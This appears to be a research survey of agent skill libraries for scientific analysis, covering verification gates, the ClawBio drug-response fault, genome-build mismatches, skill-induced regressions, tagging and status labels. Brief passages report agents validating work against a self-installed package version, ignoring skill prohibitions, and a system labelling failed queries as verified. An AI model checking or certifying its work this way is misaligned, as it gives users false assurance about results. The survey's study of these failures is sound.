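In SkillGen, repeatedly rewriting a skill was risky without a way to choose between versions. By the eighth round, the latest version scored an average of 3.1 points below having no skill, while the best version so far scored 8.1 points above it. The 8.1-point gain is probably too high, because SkillGen used the same tasks to choose the best version and to calculate its score. The 3.1-point loss doesn't have this problem, since the latest version wasn't chosen for its score.

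### An ablation in chemistry

Ma and colleagues tested SkillGen with and without its gate on tasks that included predicting the yields of chemical reactions. They report that the complete system did better for every model they tested, both on this task and in ALFWorld. However, they emphasise the gate's importance for interactive tasks such as ALFWorld, while for chemistry they emphasise the scripts and reference documents that come with the skill. The yield test had only 30 questions, so one answer changes the score by 3.3 points.

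Skills raised accuracy on yield prediction by an average of 16.1 points across six models. However, the test that skills must pass to enter the library also admitted one that lowered Mistral-Nemo's score from 13 correct answers to 6. That skill corrected three wrong answers but made ten correct ones wrong.

A shortage of test questions is a likely reason. SkillGen had 30 questions for building each chemistry skill and set aside nine of them (30%) for verification. A skill could pass with a net gain of two correct answers. If a skill had no effect and the model had an independent 43% chance of answering each question correctly, with or without it, the skill would pass 24% of the time. With eight equally useless versions to choose from, at least one would pass 64% of the time. Real answers are probably less random, so the true risk should be lower, but nine questions are too few to rule out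 a harmful skill.

### How far the results apply to scientific libraries

*Dynamic Agent Skills*, a survey by Li (2026) of 124 papers published up to May 2026, concludes that admission checks and repair are repeatedly important in libraries that change over time. It also finds that the quality of the checks has a material effect when agents learn to use skills through reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Li cautions against ranking systems across papers, because their models, tools and evaluation methods often differ. The similar drops in VeriSkill (21 points) and Skill-V (20 points) therefore don't show that their tests are equally valuable.

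Most of these experiments also had a clear signal of success, which scientific analyses often lack. A program can compare the answer to a web-search question with the known answer, Dafny either accepts a proof or rejects it, and ALFWorld records whether the agent completed its task.

SkillFoundry relies mainly on execution and synthetic-data tests, and its paper reports no ablation of them. The closest comparison is probably HASP's execution gate, which gave better results than adding skills without a gate but worse results than adding no skills. But SkillFoundry's tests are more demanding than HASP's nine trial calls, and its skills come from outside sources rather than the agent's own failures.

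A bad skill could also do more damage in HASP than in an ordinary scientific library. HASP's skills can override the agent's decisions, while an agent can ignore the instructions in a SKILL.md file. In both HASP and Skill-V, the model was learning while the library changed, so a bad skill could also affect the model's training. So the large drops in these ablations are probably not a good estimate of what would happen if SkillFoundry stopped testing its skills.

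Testing is also more important in science because a scientist may never discover that an analysis was wrong. The faulty skill will then stay in the library and affect later work. HASP, by contrast, can detect a wrong answer during training and write a new skill in response.

Testing skills one at a time can also miss conflicts between them. In a genomics library, for example, one skill might correctly normalise gene counts, and another might correctly analyse unnormalised counts. Both could pass their own tests, but an agent that normalised the counts before using the second skill could get the wrong answer. *SkillCycle* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) addresses such conflicts by testing each proposed edit on relevant tasks and then testing the whole revised collection against the old one.

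Running such tests can be affordable. Building and testing a skill with SkillGen cost about $8.20 on average, at April 2026 prices for GPT-5.4-Mini. At that rate, doing the same for all 286 SkillFoundry skills would cost about $2,300, although long scientific analyses and stronger models would cost more. Finding suitable tasks would probably be harder. A gate like SkillGen's would need dozens of tasks with trusted answers for each skill to detect modest harm reliably, and many scientific specialties don't have them.

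## Why can a verified skill still give a wrong analysis?

Even a strict admission gate checks a skill only on the inputs someone thought to try. In ClawBio, the community library of genomics skills, a specialist tried an empty file, which the developers had apparently overlooked.

### The ClawBio incident

ClawBio's drug-response skill analyzes raw data files that people can download from genetic testing companies such as 23andMe. The skill's instruction file, *PharmGx Reporter*, describes a script that looks up 31 positions in the genome, works out which versions of 12 genes the person carries, and applies published prescribing guidelines for 51 drugs.

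According to Corpas and colleagues, a community audit in the library's early weeks found that this skill returned normal results and doses for all 51 drugs when given an empty file. The skill raised no error, so a user who had supplied a damaged file could have mistaken the report for their own results.

Corpas and colleagues don't identify the fault in the code, but the way software classifies these genes suggests a likely cause. The normal version of many of them has no marker of its own, so software assigns it by default when it finds none of the known variants, as PharmCAT's *Disclaimers and Other Information* explains. An empty file contains no variants, so a program that followed only this rule would call every gene normal. Each dosing recommendation may have been correct for a person whose genes were normal.

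PharmCAT, an established program for the same job, has a second rule that prevents this. Under its *VCF Requirements*, the input file must give a result for every position the user wants considered, including the normal ones. PharmCAT treats a missing position as unknown, and its developers have refused to add an option to treat it as normal.

A demonstration run would not have exposed ClawBio's fault. The skill comes with an artificial patient who has results at all 31 positions, so the faulty code could produce a sensible report. In The Bioinformatics CRO Podcast's *Episode 82 with Manuel Corpas* (early March 2026), ClawBio's creator said that he looked at contributed code himself, but that none of the skills was mature yet.

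After the audit, the project disclosed and fixed the fault. On 2 June 2026, Corpas and colleagues ran the skill on an empty file, a file with unrelated content and a file with only comments. Each time, the skill stopped with a file-format error and a failure exit code, which an agent can detect. A valid 23andMe file still produced a complete report.

Corpas maintains ClawBio, but the retest is simple and anyone can repeat it, so it is good evidence that the original fault is gone. However, none of the three bad files contained genotypes. A correctly formatted file with only 20 of the 31 positions would be a harder test, because the skill would have to identify which genes it could no longer assess. The instruction file lists "insufficient" as one of four possible recommendations, which would suit those genes, but the retest didn't cover this case.

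Better test inputs are less help when the data don't suit the procedure, the procedure is wrong, two steps use different reference genomes, or the agent doesn't follow the skill. (A sound skill can also become wrong later, when the software it depends on changes.)

### Correct procedures and unsuitable data

A skill can apply a sound method to a kind of data on which the method has never been validated. Corpas and colleagues give the example of a program that learned to identify cell types from healthy tissue and is then used on diseased tissue. If it can only choose among the healthy types, it will give every abnormal cell a healthy label. More tests on healthy tissue would not reveal the problem.

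Another example is a polygenic risk score, which estimates a person's risk of a disease from many genetic variants. Corpas and colleagues expect an agent with no instructions about population to choose a model based mainly on people of European ancestry, because such models are the easiest to find. The calculation would run correctly but give poorly calibrated scores for people of other ancestries.

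A library can't rule out such mismatches in advance, because they depend on the data each user supplies. But a skill can record what kind of data its developers validated it on, compare new data with that record, and stop or warn the user if the two differ. Corpas and colleagues write that suitable statistical methods already exist but that agents' pipelines don't routinely include them.

Sometimes the data can't settle the question. The TPMT gene affects the safe dose of some drugs that suppress the immune system. A person can carry two harmful variants, either both on one copy of the gene or one on each copy. In the first case the other copy still works, while in the second neither works properly. Many data files don't record which variants are on the same copy. For those files, PharmCAT reports the first possibility, which means intermediate enzyme activity, but its documentation includes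 a warning that the second, which means poor activity, remains possible. A skill that left out the warning would still pass a test in which the artificial patient had both variants on one copy.

### Wrong procedures that run

The gene CYP2D6 affects how the body processes codeine and many other drugs. Some people have extra copies of the whole gene, and others lack a copy. PharmCAT doesn't determine CYP2D6 status from an ordinary file of variants, so users have to supply it from another source. ClawBio's skill covers CYP2D6 but extracts only single-position variants. A person with an extra working copy could have normal results at all those positions. Unless the skill warned about this, it could report normal metabolism for someone who converts codeine to morphine unusually fast.

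Testing with an artificial patient defined by 31 positions can't expose this weakness, because the test data don't include the number of gene copies. Testing with samples from people with laboratory-measured copy numbers could expose it, and so could a specialist who read the instructions.

Extraction can also introduce wrong procedures if the sources don't make clear what worked. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, had a model write skills from records of earlier attempts at command-line tasks. In one comparison, each skill drew on three successful attempts and two failed ones. When the records were labeled as successes or failures, an agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 74.6% of the tasks with the resulting skills. Without the labels, it solved 40.0%, fewer than the 50.0% it solved with no skill. The labels made little difference when all five attempts had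 succeeded.

Official documentation probably contains mostly successful attempts. Notebooks and research repositories are riskier sources because they can contain abandoned analyses and rarely mark analyses that later turned out to be wrong.

### Mixed reference genomes

A position in the human genome is meaningful only relative to a particular reference sequence. Two versions of the reference, GRCh37 and GRCh38, are in common use, and the same variant usually has a different position in each. For example, one variant that reduces the body's ability to activate the heart drug clopidogrel is at position 96,541,616 of chromosome 10 in GRCh37 and at 94,781,859 in GRCh38.

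Suppose one skill produces a file with GRCh37 positions and the next skill reads them as GRCh38. The second skill will look for the clopidogrel variant about 1.76 million bases from its position in the file and find nothing. If it treats missing results as normal, it will report a normal response to the drug. The file's format is valid, and both skills may have passed their own tests, because each developer used test data that matched the code.

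Corpas and colleagues warn that agents could make this mistake when they chain tools with different defaults. Data and tools that use different reference versions are easy to find. According to PharmCAT's documentation, 23andMe was using GRCh37 in May 2021, while PharmCAT requires GRCh38. The whole-genome sample data that ClawBio distributes also use GRCh37. A skill can prevent the error by requiring the user to name the reference version and stopping if it is the wrong one. Looking up variants by catalogue number instead of position also avoids it.

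### Agents that misapply or ignore a skill

Jiang and colleagues also studied how agents use skills. They assembled 528 sets of three runs. In each set, an agent attempted the same task with no record of past attempts, with cleaned-up records of past attempts, and with a skill written from those records. It succeeded in 59.1% of runs with no records, 55.9% with the records and 61.9% with the skill. A language model then labeled each run with its main success or failure pattern. The table shows how often five of the failure labels occurred.

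| Failure | Without a skill | With a skill |
|---|---|---|
| Software environment not working | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| Output in the wrong format | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| Wrong algorithm or logic | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| Work checked without running it | 12.5% | 11.7% |
| Skill's guidance misapplied or ignored | 0.8% | 10.0% |

The skills nearly eliminated setup failures, which usually produce an error message. They had little effect on wrong algorithms and inadequate checking, which are more dangerous in science because the output can look normal.

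The last row needs careful reading because a run without a skill has no guidance to ignore. Some of the 10.0% would probably have failed without a skill too, but under another label. The totals are consistent with this. With a skill, failures of execution and checking fell from 197 runs to 124, while failures to apply guidance properly, combined with outside limits such as running out of time, rose from 19 to 78. Only 14 more runs succeeded with a skill than without one.

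These labels are also less certain than the success rates. A person who checked how Jiang and colleagues built the categories agreed with the model on 95.8% of 238 sample descriptions. That supports the categories but doesn't show how accurately the model labelled the 1,584 runs.

For a scientific skill, this means that a correct instruction isn't enough, so critical checks belong in a script that can stop the analysis.

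### Failures caused by relevant skills

A failed run with a skill doesn't prove that the skill caused the failure, because the agent might have failed without it. To find cases where the skill was at fault, Dong, Gao and colleagues compared pairs of runs with the same task, model and software, where only the skill differed (*Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, 2026). They used tasks from SkillsBench and SWE-Skills-Bench and added similar skills from public marketplaces. The agent was OpenCode running Claude Opus 4.6.

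They looked for tasks that the agent failed with one skill but completed without a skill or with a different one. After removing duplicates and unclear cases, they had 125 failures, to which they assigned these causes:

| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Required element done incorrectly | 46 | A ratio reported where the task asked for a percentage |
| Required element left out | 36 | No setting for the choice of model |
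| Output in the wrong place | 24 | Files outside the requested directory |
| Wrong software environment | 13 | Checks run against a different version of a package |
| Procedure too long to finish | 4 | Exploration and setup that use up the budget |
| Skill outside its proper scope | 2 | Advice for building applications applied to maintaining a library |

In most failures, the skill was on topic, but the agent treated its examples or defaults as the task's requirements. One task asked for net exports as a percentage of GDP. With the skill, the agent divided correctly but didn't multiply by 100, so its values were 100 times too small. Only two failures came from a skill that didn't fit the task's scope.

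The environment failures show how an agent's own checks can mislead it. In one task, the agent had to add a file to openpyxl, a Python package for spreadsheets. The project's copy was too old to run, so the agent installed a newer version elsewhere and tested its work against that. The work then failed the benchmark's tests, which used the project's copy. In the successful run, the agent had repaired the old copy instead.

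Because the researchers selected these failures, the figures show how skills do harm but not how often. Only 38 of the 125 are regressions, where the agent succeeded without a skill. The other 87 show only that one skill was worse than another, because the successful run used a different skill rather than none. In most of those, the agent would probably also have failed without a skill.

Dong and colleagues also built a tool that uses GPT-5.5 to identify the cause of a failure. It agreed with the researchers' exact label in 111 of the 125 cases. But the tool starts from a failure that someone has already confirmed by comparing two runs, so a scientist can't use it on a single plausible result with no known correct answer to check it against.

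### Three ways skills cause regressions

Tank and Nama (2026), in *The Regression Tax*, provide better evidence of how common regressions are. They tested three agents, each a different combination of model and host, on 94 questions about US Treasury documents and 392 spreadsheet tasks. Each agent attempted every task without skills and with each of three skill libraries, for 5,832 runs in total. A pipeline had built the libraries from the agents' earlier failures.

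Across all the comparisons, the agents solved a task only with skills 553 times and only without them 324 times. These 324 regressions cancelled out 59% of the gains. Based on the published pass rates, the agents succeeded without skills in 2,844 comparisons, and they failed with skills in about 11% of those.

The true rate of harm is probably lower. Tank and Nama ran each task once per condition, so chance variation between runs could explain some of the regressions. They also traced 32 of the 243 spreadsheet regressions to the benchmark's grading software, which couldn't calculate some newer Excel formulas and so marked correct answers wrong.

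Tank and Nama propose three causes of regressions, which they studied most closely in the 81 regressions on document questions:

- The skill leads the agent to the wrong input. This accounted for 59 cases. One question asked for the difference in public-works spending between 1934 and 1946. Without skills, the agent read 549 and 407 and answered 142. With them, it read 949 for 1934 and answered 542. The subtraction was correct both times.
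- A skill's description affects the agent even though the agent never opens the skill. This accounted for 14 cases. On a question about customs duties, the agent answered 37.708% without skills, which was correct, and 38.757% with each of the three libraries. It never opened a skill, but two of the descriptions contained the words "revised" and "customs".
- The skill's procedure replaces a check that the agent would otherwise have made on its answer. Tank and Nama found this in three cases, each of which also involved a wrong input.

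The remaining five cases had no clear cause. One author assigned all the labels, and most individual cases could have other explanations, including chance.

A scientific agent could easily make the first kind of mistake, such as using the wrong release of a dataset or the wrong column of a table. Testing a script on a prepared file would not reveal it, because the test's author has already chosen the right input. The second kind is hard to test for, because a skill's tests normally load the skill. A library would also have to check what happens when an agent sees the description during unrelated work. Descriptions helped in many of Tank and Nama's spreadsheet runs, so removing them isn't an obvious solution.

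The evidence for the third cause is weak. Tank and Nama describe an agent that reported a change of −4.816% when the question asked for the absolute change, 4.815%. Checking the sign would have caught this, but they classified the case as an input error. Dong and colleagues mostly found the opposite problem. In 182 pairs of runs, both runs succeeded but the one with the skill took much more time or text. The most common reason, in 67 pairs, was excessive checking. A skill could still give an agent false confidence, but neither study shows that this happens often.

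### What a pass says about a skill

A test result is only informative if unsound skills usually fail. The following numbers are invented. Suppose a pipeline produces 1,000 candidate skills, of which 700 are scientifically sound and 300 are not. The test passes 98% of the sound skills and 60% of the unsound ones. The chance that a skill is sound, given that it has passed, is then

0.70 × 0.98 / (0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.60) ≈ 0.79.

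The table compares this test with a stricter one that passes only 10% of the unsound skills.

| Test | Sound skills that pass | Unsound skills that pass | Chance that a skill that passes is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 60% of unsound skills | 686 | 180 | 79% |
| Passes 10% of unsound skills | 686 | 30 | 96% |

Passing the weaker test raises the chance that a skill is sound from 70% to only 79%. In a library of 286 skills, the size of SkillFoundry's, about 60 would be unsound if all had passed the weaker test, and about 12 if all had passed the stricter one.

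The chance that a skill that passes is sound also depends on the share of candidates that were sound before testing. If only 40% were sound, a pass would mean a 52% chance of soundness with the weaker test and 87% with the stricter one. The same label could therefore justify more trust in a field with good documentation than in one where the pipeline had to rely on old notebooks.

Running the weaker test again would add almost nothing, because the same faults would pass again. A second test with the same pass rates would raise the chance from 79% to 86% if it missed faults independently of the first. Adding a different kind of check is therefore usually better than adding another of the same kind.

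These figures also cover only the skill. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the user's data suit the skill 90% of the time and the agent applies it properly 90% of the time. If all three conditions are independent, the chance that they all hold is 0.96 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 78%, even after the stricter test. Checking the user's data or the agent's work would then probably prevent more errors than making the skill's test even stricter.

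Shen and colleagues don't report either pass rate for SkillFoundry. To estimate how many unsound skills pass, a developer could damage some sound ones, for example by removing the correction for multiple testing, reversing the baseline, or shifting every genomic position by one. The developer could then count how many of the damaged skills the test catches. The result would depend on the faults chosen, but it would be more informative than a library's overall pass rate.

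### Shared faults and shared repairs

None of these errors is unique to skills. Corpas and colleagues acknowledge that traditionally developed bioinformatics software can also turn missing data into a plausible result. AI PatchLab's *dataelement/Clawith* describes the same kind of failure outside science. A security scanner crashed while writing its report and left an empty file. AI PatchLab's software read the file as "no results", so the final report omitted 43 findings and looked clean.

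An error in a shared skill needs only one repair, and more people have a chance to notice it than if it were in a private script. If 100 laboratories each write their own script, fixing an error in one leaves the other 99 unchanged. An outsider found ClawBio's fault because they could inspect the library and try it.

But sharing a skill also means sharing its faults. Suppose any script has a 10% chance of containing a serious error. If 100 laboratories write their scripts independently, about ten will have an error, and their results may disagree with the others'. If all 100 use one skill, the expected number with an error is still ten, but there is a 90% chance that none of them has it and a 10% chance that they all do. If they all do, their results would agree, which would look like confirmation.

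The contrast is smaller if agents would otherwise write new code each time. Agents that run the same model may make similar mistakes in every laboratory, with no shared file that anyone could correct.

A repair also reaches only the people who update their copy. ClawBio's drug-response skill has at least two listings on the ClawHub marketplace. For one of them, ClawHub found no source or homepage in the registry record, although the skill's file named one. ClawHub's *Pharmgx Reporter* (2026) lists a version 0.1.0 that an automated security scan rated "benign" with high confidence on 25 February. The repaired skill that Corpas and colleagues tested in June was also version 0.1.0, so users can't tell from the version number whether their copy includes the fix. Updating the skill also doesn't correct reports it has already produced.

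Sharing a skill is most likely to reduce errors when specialists use it, report its faults and receive the repaired version. A popular skill with an active maintainer may meet these conditions. They are harder to meet in a large library of extracted skills, where a fault can spread through copies of a skill that no specialist has read.

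## How do domain tags and status labels affect which skill an agent uses?

Suppose a library has two skills for finding genes whose activity differs between conditions: an untested one for bulk tissue and a verified one for single cells. An agent with bulk data should choose the untested skill and check the results carefully, because the verified skill is for the wrong kind of data. To choose well, the agent needs to know the scope and status of both skills before it opens either.

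When choosing a skill, the agent usually sees only names and descriptions, and in a large library a search step may already have narrowed these to a short list. A domain tag or status label elsewhere in the skill can affect the choice only if the author repeats it in the description or the search software or host acts on it.

Authors can partly make up for this by putting tags into the description. The description of K-Dense's method-validation skill, which Kassis and colleagues print in full, lists more than 30 phrases that should lead an agent to the skill, from "linearity" to "ICH Q2", but doesn't mention what testing the skill has had.

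### Three tagging schemes

| Library | Skills | Groups | Basis for grouping | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillFoundry | 286 | 27 domains, 254 subdomains | Scientific field and task | Deciding what to extract next |
| SkillCenter | 216,938 | 24 bundles | Topic for technical sources, journal or publisher for most research papers | Deciding what to install and search |
| Scientific Agent Skills | 163 | 16 categories | Main purpose of the skill | Describing the library in a paper |

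SkillFoundry's tags are the most specific. Shen and colleagues use them mainly to steer extraction, but an agent that found the right subdomain would have very few skills left to choose from.

SkillCenter assigns each skill to a bundle based on the settings its pipeline used to collect the source. For research papers, the tag therefore indicates where a procedure was published rather than what it is for. The PLOS ONE bundle has 13,887 skills from biology, medicine, engineering and the social sciences. A researcher who wants a method for analysing survival times might have to search that bundle, the PLOS Medicine bundle and several others. Sha and colleagues chose journals because they are a natural and citable way to divide the literature, but this division is more useful for tracing a skill to its source than for finding one.

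SkillCenter can also choose bundles automatically by looking for files such as `pyproject.toml` in the user's project. Such a file shows that the project uses Python, but a geneticist and a climate scientist could both have one.

Kassis and colleagues categorize skills in the K-Dense library that query a named database as data retrieval, regardless of scientific field. If a host used these categories as a filter, an agent that searched only the "genomics" category would miss a skill for querying a genomics database.

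### When grouping helps a search

*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) compared choosing a skill from a flat list with choosing a domain first and then a skill within it. With 120 skills, models chose correctly about 45–63% of the time from the flat list. Choosing a domain first kept accuracy at about 72–85% for every library size tested. The test conditions favoured choosing a domain first, because the domain boundaries matched the clusters of easily confused skills. The models, which included GPT-4o, are also old.

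Grouping worked much less well in *SkillGATE* (2026), which measured how often a search ranked the right skill first as the library grew from 1,000 to 26,262 skills. Accuracy fell by 37.88 percentage points for a search using only a tree of categories, compared with 10.38 points for ranking by similarity and 15.60 for following links between related skills. Combining the tree and the links gave the highest accuracy at every size and the smallest drop.

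The likely reason is that a tree search can't recover from choosing a wrong branch. If a search picks the right branch 90% of the time at each level, it will reach the right skill 81% of the time in a tree with two levels, but only 66% in one with four. Links between skills give the search a way to get from a wrong branch to the right skill. A domain tag is therefore safer as one clue among several than as a strict filter, especially for work that crosses fields. A drug-response skill, for example, could reasonably be tagged as genomics, pharmacology or clinical medicine.

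### How distinct are the descriptions?

Kassis and colleagues measured how similar the 163 K-Dense descriptions are. They represented each description as a list of word weights that favour words rare in the rest of the library. For every pair of lists a and b, they calculated the cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 0 when two descriptions share no counted words and 1 when their weights are proportional.

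For the median skill, the closest of the other 162 descriptions had a similarity of only 0.15. The highest similarity in the library was 0.40, between the skills for datamol and RDKit, two chemistry toolkits. K-Dense reduces the risk of confusion by naming a similar skill in some descriptions and explaining when to prefer it. It does this for 17 of the 20 most similar pairs, but not for the infographics and scientific schematics skills, which have a similarity of 0.36.

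Shared words are only a rough guide to which skills a model would confuse. "Finds differentially expressed genes" and "compares transcript abundance between groups" share no important words but could describe the same task. Kassis and colleagues didn't test whether agents choose the right skill. They recommend installing only the skills a project needs, and their documentation advises users to name the skills they want.

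As a library grows, a new skill can displace an older one with a similar description. *Skill++* (2026) tested a method that rewrites each new skill's metadata to distinguish it from similar existing skills. The method nearly eliminated displacement and halved the errors in which generic or redundant skills filled the short list.

Zeng, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Group of Skills*, tested how much a search depends on metadata. Their system retrieves small groups of related skills and gives the agent a brief on where to start, which skills provide support, what to check and what to avoid. With GPT-5.4 and a library of 2,000 skills, the agent averaged 39.4% on SkillsBench, compared with 25.3% without skills. The system kept 91.9% of its score when they blanked half the metadata before building the search index, and 91.4% when it had only raw names and descriptions.

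These percentages understate the loss, because the agent would have scored 25.3% with no skills. Blanking half the metadata lowered its score from 39.4% to about 36.2% (91.9% of 39.4%), which removed nearly a quarter of the skills' benefit. However, this drop of about three points could be chance, since the uncertainty was about six points either way when Zeng and colleagues compared their system with another search method on the same tasks. The test also covered metadata in general, so it doesn't show how much domain tags contribute.

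### Finding a skill in a large collection

The SkillsBench results described earlier came from agents that already had suitable skills. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested agents under increasingly realistic conditions. They used 84 SkillsBench tasks, three models and a collection of 34,198 public skills, and ran each task three times in each setting. The table shows the percentage of runs that passed.

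| Setting | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable skills, with an order to load them all | 55.4 | 38.5 | 41.2 |
| Suitable skills, agent decides what to load | 51.2 | 38.9 | 31.6 |
| Suitable skills mixed with distractors | 43.5 | – | 33.7 |
| Agent searches a collection that includes the suitable skills | 40.1 | 33.5 | 26.7 |
| Agent searches a collection without them | 38.4 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
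| No skills | 35.4 | 21.8 | 20.5 |

For Claude, the benefit of skills fell from 20.0 points to 4.7 when it had to search for them. Most of that loss appeared even without a search, when Claude was given the suitable skills mixed with distractors, usually in a set of just five. Its score in that setting was 11.9 points lower than when it had to load every suitable skill. Claude loaded all the suitable skills in only 49% of runs without distractors and 31% with them.

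Loading more skills doesn't necessarily improve an agent's score. When suitable skills were available, Kimi loaded at least one in 86% of runs and Claude in 62%, but telling Kimi to load them all didn't change its score. When the collection contained no suitable skills, Kimi and Qwen scored slightly lower than with no skills. Claude scored 3.0 points higher, which is about eight more passes in 252 runs and could be chance.

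The method of searching made a large difference. The table shows the share of the suitable skills that appeared in the top five results.

| Search method | Suitable skills in the top five |
|---|---|
| Agent searches repeatedly by keyword | 26.6% |
| One search by meaning, using the task description | 47.0% |
| Agent searches repeatedly by keyword and meaning, names and descriptions only | 63.5% |
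| The same, with the full instructions also indexed | 65.5% |

Indexing the full instructions added only two points, so names and descriptions held most of the information this search could use. But even the best method missed about a third of the suitable skills.

SkillCenter's keyword search indexes only titles and domains. Sha and colleagues tested it with 18 tasks that asked for specific details from research papers, such as reagent doses and sample sizes. The library had a skill containing the answers to each task. Four models attempted every task, and all 72 attempts failed when the models used the skills that the search returned. When the researchers supplied the right skill directly, 50 attempts succeeded. The tasks are narrow tests of recall, but the results show that agents can fail because they can't find the knowledge they need, even when the library contains it.

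Irrelevant skills can also lower an agent's success rate. On 1,979 programming and data tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 87% without skills and 83% with the three skills that ranked highest in SkillCenter's search. It solved 84% with three deliberately irrelevant skills of similar length, so most of the loss probably came from the extra text.

A separate selection step can help agents load the skills they need. In *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026), agents given 100 extra, irrelevant skills loaded 53.3% of the skills they needed. When a language model first picked a shortlist, they loaded 73.0%, and the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts rose from 49.4% to 54.9%.

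### Opening a skill and following it

Choosing the right skill is only useful if the agent then follows it. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL-USE*, measured both steps with 79 real skills and 177 tasks. They scored each run as

score = T × (0.7C + 0.3B),

where T is 1 if the agent opened the skill and 0 otherwise. C is the weighted share of the required steps that it followed, and B is the weighted share of the skill's prohibitions that it respected.

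They tested eight models, each in two hosts. In the results selected here, C and B cover only the runs in which the agent opened the skill.

| Model and host | Opened the skill | C | B | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Claude Code | 97.2% | 0.625 | 0.723 | 0.613 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 96.6% | 0.490 | 0.709 | 0.503 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 94.0% | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.597 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Code | 32.4% | 0.588 | 0.699 | 0.250 |
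| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Codex | 65.0% | 0.571 | 0.701 | 0.379 |

The best average score was 0.613. GPT-5.5 almost always opened the skill but often departed from its procedure. In Claude Code, DeepSeek usually didn't open the skill, but when it did, it followed the procedure almost as well as GPT-5.5. Better tags could help DeepSeek open the skill more often there, but they would do little for GPT-5.5. Newer models may be better at both opening skills and following them.

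Agents chose the right skill less often with ten skills installed than with one. Going from ten to 30 made little further difference. In most failures, the agent opened no skill at all, and it rarely chose the wrong one. Unopened skills were also the main problem for Claude in the previous experiment.

Agents also opened skills that they didn't need. Han and colleagues wrote 53 tasks that shared a topic with a skill but didn't require its procedure. Among six models, those that used skills best on suitable tasks tended to be worse at avoiding them on these 53. A domain tag could add to this problem, since it would show that the topic matches but not that the procedure applies.

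An agent that opens a skill but follows it badly can do worse than it would without the skill. Han and colleagues compared 779 runs in which the agent opened the skill with runs of the same tasks without skills. When agents scored below about 0.5 for following the skill, they completed less of the task than without it, and when they scored above that, they completed more. The low scores may partly reflect skills that suited the task poorly, so the comparison doesn't prove that following them more closely would have helped.

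### Tags as limits on use

A tag such as "genomics" helps an agent find a skill but doesn't show when the skill shouldn't be used. The skill also needs a scope statement that rules out those uses, such as "not for single-cell data" or "not for patient care".

Kassis and colleagues searched all 163 instruction files in the K-Dense library for wording likely to indicate explicit scope limits. They read the matches and confirmed 10 with a clear limiting clause. Five were among the nine skills for clinical, regulatory and translational research, and two were among the six for medical imaging, neuroscience and pathology. The true number may be higher because the search could have missed unusual wording.

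The library's README has broader warnings, including one that its imaging and pathology skills are for research only. But the agent loads the instruction file rather than the README, so it may never see these warnings. A person who installs a single skill by name may not see them either.

Writing a limit in the instruction file doesn't guarantee that an agent will respect it. In SKILL-USE, no combination of model and host respected more than about 72% of the prohibitions in the skills it opened. Those prohibitions concerned actions rather than the scope of a whole skill, but the result suggests that important scope limits, like other critical checks, belong in a script. K-Dense's clinical reporting skill is a partial example. It requires a verified list of source facts before the agent produces any output, and under its instructions the agent must stop if the support for a statement is missing.

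A genomics skill's record could also address the ancestry gap that Corpas and colleagues describe. It could list the ancestries in the validation data, the number of people in each group and the groups on which nobody has tested the skill.

If this record were only in the metadata, the agent would read it after choosing the skill, when it could still warn the user. A short version in the description could affect the choice. Adding 20 tokens to each of the 163 K-Dense descriptions would use 3,260 tokens, or 1.6% of a 200,000-token context window. That seems reasonable for skills whose validity depends on the population.

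### Do agents act on status labels?

No published experiment appears to have tested how changing only a skill's verification or provenance label affects which skill an agent chooses. The closest evidence is about the results tools return.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, changed the relevant part of correct tool results before giving them to 14 models. When a web search returned a plausible wrong answer, the models repeated it 68.0% of the time on average, often even on questions they could answer correctly without searching. Labelling a result's reliability as low or high helped somewhat, and the "low" label reduced the use of wrong answers in every model that received the labels. More detailed information on sources and reliability had only a modest effect. Instructions to verify results gave the best overall balance, because they worked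 for all three kinds of tool and largely preserved accuracy when the results were correct.

A skill marked "untested" might similarly make an agent more careful, particularly if the host also tells the agent to check the skill's output. But the effect could be different, because an agent can compare the claim in a search result with other sources, whereas a skill is a procedure it is supposed to follow.

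*Know When to Trust the Skill* (Unlu, 2026) studied something broader than the direct effect of status labels. It gave 150 written scenarios to Gemini 3.1 Pro and scored what the model decided to do next. In 50 of them, a relevant skill was malicious or out of date. With an ordinary prompt, the model handled none of these 50 correctly. It handled all 50 correctly with a prompt that made it assess its own knowledge, the skill's trustworthiness and the need for a preliminary check. Without the part about trust, it handled 25 correctly.

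This suggests that a model can reject a bad skill if its prompt makes trust part of the decision. But Unlu removed a whole mechanism for weighing trust, so the result doesn't show what a label alone would do. The scenarios also didn't require the model to carry out a task, and a malicious skill is a different problem from a well-meant one that uses the wrong statistical test.

A label can mislead agents that act on it if it certifies less than it seems to. *Natural-Language Zero-Knowledge Verification via Skeptical MCP Tools* (2026) describes a system that tagged answers as "backed by" its proving software. The tag meant only that the agent had called the software. All 252 answers that ended after a single call had the tag, including some where the query had failed with a "not found" error. A "verified" label on a skill could cause the same misunderstanding if it means only that the skill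 had a brief test run.

Search software can filter skills by label without relying on the agent's judgment. SkillCenter's search can exclude skills below a chosen quality score, but a minimum of 4 would still admit about 86% of the pipeline's skills. The search also removes source addresses before the agent receives a skill, to keep the agent from producing outdated or invented links, so the agent can't use the address to judge the source.

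Metere proposes that the host require a person's approval for irreversible actions when the skill behind them is labeled unverified, but not when the skill has passed a suitable verification process. Metere argues that people who had to approve every such action would soon do so without looking. A host could treat scientific labels similarly, for example by requiring a researcher to review any result from an untested skill. For this to work across libraries, the libraries would need to agree on where to put the label and what each value means.

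## What can an auditor learn from a skill's provenance?

When a published result looks wrong and an agent used skills to do the analysis, an auditor needs both run provenance and source provenance. Run provenance shows which versions of the skills the agent used, and source provenance shows where those skills came from.

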